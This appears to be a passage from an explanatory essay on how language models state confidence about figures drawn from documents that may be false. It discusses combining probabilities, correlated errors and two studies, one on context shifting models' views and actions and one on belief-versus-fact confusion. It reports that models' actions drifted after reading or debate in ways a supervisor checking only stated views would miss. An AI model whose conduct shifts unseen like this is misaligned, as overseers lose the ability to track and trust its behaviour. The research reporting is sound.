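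A supervisor who sees all three confidence figures might multiply them, but 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.86, which is too high because none of the figures includes the chance that the report is false. If the models had reported overall confidence instead, the supervisor would have seen 0.76, 0.72 and 0.69. Multiplying these would give about 0.38, which is too low because it counts the same doubts several times. To combine the numbers correctly, the supervisor needs to know which kind of confidence they measure.

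Agreement between models can mislead in a similar way. Suppose two models read the same report separately and both answer "€412 million, 95%". A supervisor who treats them as independent sources, each wrong 5% of the time, might put the chance that both are wrong at 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Their agreement makes a misreading unlikely, but if the report is forged, both models will copy the same false figure, so the answer is still only about 80% likely to be right.

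### When reading for one task affects the next

A supervisor may also assume that what a model reads for a task affects only that task. This would be reasonable if the model only supposed that the material was true, because a supposition doesn't guide action outside the exercise. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a model's views change as text builds up in its prompt.

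Each model answered a question, did a task, and then answered the same question again. In some tasks, another model argued against the first model's position on moral dilemmas or on requests that raised safety concerns. In others, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched these subjects online. For the reading and research tasks, the questions covered 51 political issues, such as gun control and a ban on single-use plastics.

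Geng and colleagues measured changes in both what the models said and what they did. To measure actions, they gave the models practical tasks in which the choices implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant may imply support for veganism. Another model judged which position each action reflected. The table shows the percentage of positions that changed after reading and research.

| Model | Stated view, after reading | Stated view, after research | Action, after reading | Action, after research |
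|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |

Argument had larger effects. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated views and 40.6% of its actions, compared with 24.9% and 40.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When another model used a specific persuasion technique, stated views changed early in the conversation, while actions kept changing as it grew longer.

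The abstract says that changes in action align with changes in stated views, but the detailed results show only a partial match. Similar percentages also don't show that the same positions changed, because a model could state a new view on gun control and act differently on plastics. A supervisor who checked only GPT-5's stated views after online research would have seen almost no change, although about a tenth of its actions had changed.

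Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. But chance doesn't explain why reading consistently moved stated views towards the politics of the text. Not every change is a fault, because a book can contain good evidence that a reader may reasonably learn from.

But evidence on the issue in question doesn't seem to explain most of the effect. In a smaller test, Geng and colleagues blanked out between 10 and 200 of the sentences most closely related to each political question. Grok 4 still changed its stated view in 83% to 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. A text's general outlook may therefore influence a model even on subjects the text hardly discusses. But the researchers chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, so some relevant evidence may have remained.

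Nobody had asked the models to believe what they read. If they had only supposed it for the length of the task, their later answers should not have changed. They may have come to believe some of it, or they may have treated the earlier text as a clue to the kind of answer the user wanted. The risk for a supervisor is similar either way. A model that has spent an hour summarising a company's optimistic brochures may assess the company's loan application differently, even if the application doesn't mention the brochures.

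The study measured the changes immediately after each task, with the material still in the prompt. One precaution is to start a new conversation for the loan decision and carry over only the facts it requires. Each fact should come with its source, since without one "revenue was €412 million" would look like established fact in the new conversation.

### Saying which question is being asked

A user can avoid much of the ambiguity by asking a more precise question, and research on a related confusion suggests that this can work well. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but when X was false, models often said no. They answered whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it.

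*Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, the study's conference abstract, reports that telling nine models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 51% to 88%. The full paper covers ten models and 18 ways of expressing belief or doubt. For four of these ("I believe", "I think", "I suppose" and "I am certain"), the same instruction raised average accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%. Requiring the models to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%.

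The gain was largest for models that had done badly. With the verb "believe", Qwen 3.5 35B rose from 33% to 96%, while Llama 3.3 70B, already at 93%, rose to 100%. These models could evidently answer the question about the user's belief but often mistook it for a different one. Nguyen and Salim also intervened inside each model to reduce its attention to the claim while it answered. This clearly helped only one of the ten models, so a plain instruction is more dependable.

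Nguyen and Salim's models answered a question about the world when the user had asked about a belief. The lender's model may do the opposite and answer about the report when the lender has asked about the world. The lender could therefore add, "Give the probability that this was the company's actual revenue, allowing for errors or fraud in the report." Someone summarising the report could instead ask how likely the summary is to match the text.

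Nguyen and Salim used multiple-choice questions in single exchanges, so whether such wording corrects stated probabilities is still untested. They also warn that an instruction against fact-checking could suppress corrections that users need. For the lender, "don't fact-check the document" would be the worst instruction, because it asks the model to ignore the doubt that matters.

### Stating the condition or giving two numbers

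The model can also make its answer clearer, whatever the user asked. The shortest way is to state the condition, as in "€412 million, 95% if the report is accurate." A fuller answer gives both figures, such as "95% if the report is accurate, 78% allowing for the chance that it isn't."

Two figures give the lender a number to act on and show the source of the doubt. They also let the lender replace the model's probability that the report is true with their own. A lender who confirms the accounts with a reliable auditor can return to 95%. One who discovers false invoices, and now thinks the report equally likely to be true or false, can lower the figure to close to half of 95%.

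The overall figure is useful only if the model has some basis for judging the report. If it has no information about who wrote the report or whether anyone checked it, 78% would be little more than a guess, though it could be mistaken for a measurement. In that case it is better to state the condition, so that the lender can see what remains to be checked and isn't led to think the model has checked it.

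Either remedy makes reports longer, and readers may skip what they have seen many times. Repeating a condition under 30 figures from the same annual report adds nothing after the first time. One sentence at the top can replace the repetitions: "All figures assume that the annual report is accurate, which is about 80% likely." This also shows that the figures could all be wrong together, which 30 separate confidence levels would not.

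When the figures come from different sources, a second number is worth including only if it could affect a decision. In the revenue example, the gap between the two figures is 0.85 times the chance that the report is false. If the report is 99% likely to be accurate, the gap is less than one percentage point, and a reader loses almost nothing if the model omits the second number. The gap passes five points once the chance that the report is accurate falls below about 94%. A fixed cut-off won't suit every decision, but it would limit second numbers to documents where the gap is large enough to matter.

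Length matters much less when models pass results to each other. Each result can include a confidence level, the input it assumes and the original source, and the last model can combine these into a short statement for the supervisor. In the borrowing example, this might be "69% overall. The main doubt is whether the annual report is accurate (80%)." The supervisor can then see that checking the report would help most. Confirming it would raise the chance that the borrowing limit is right from 69% to 86%, while making any one of the three models perfect would raise it only to 72%.
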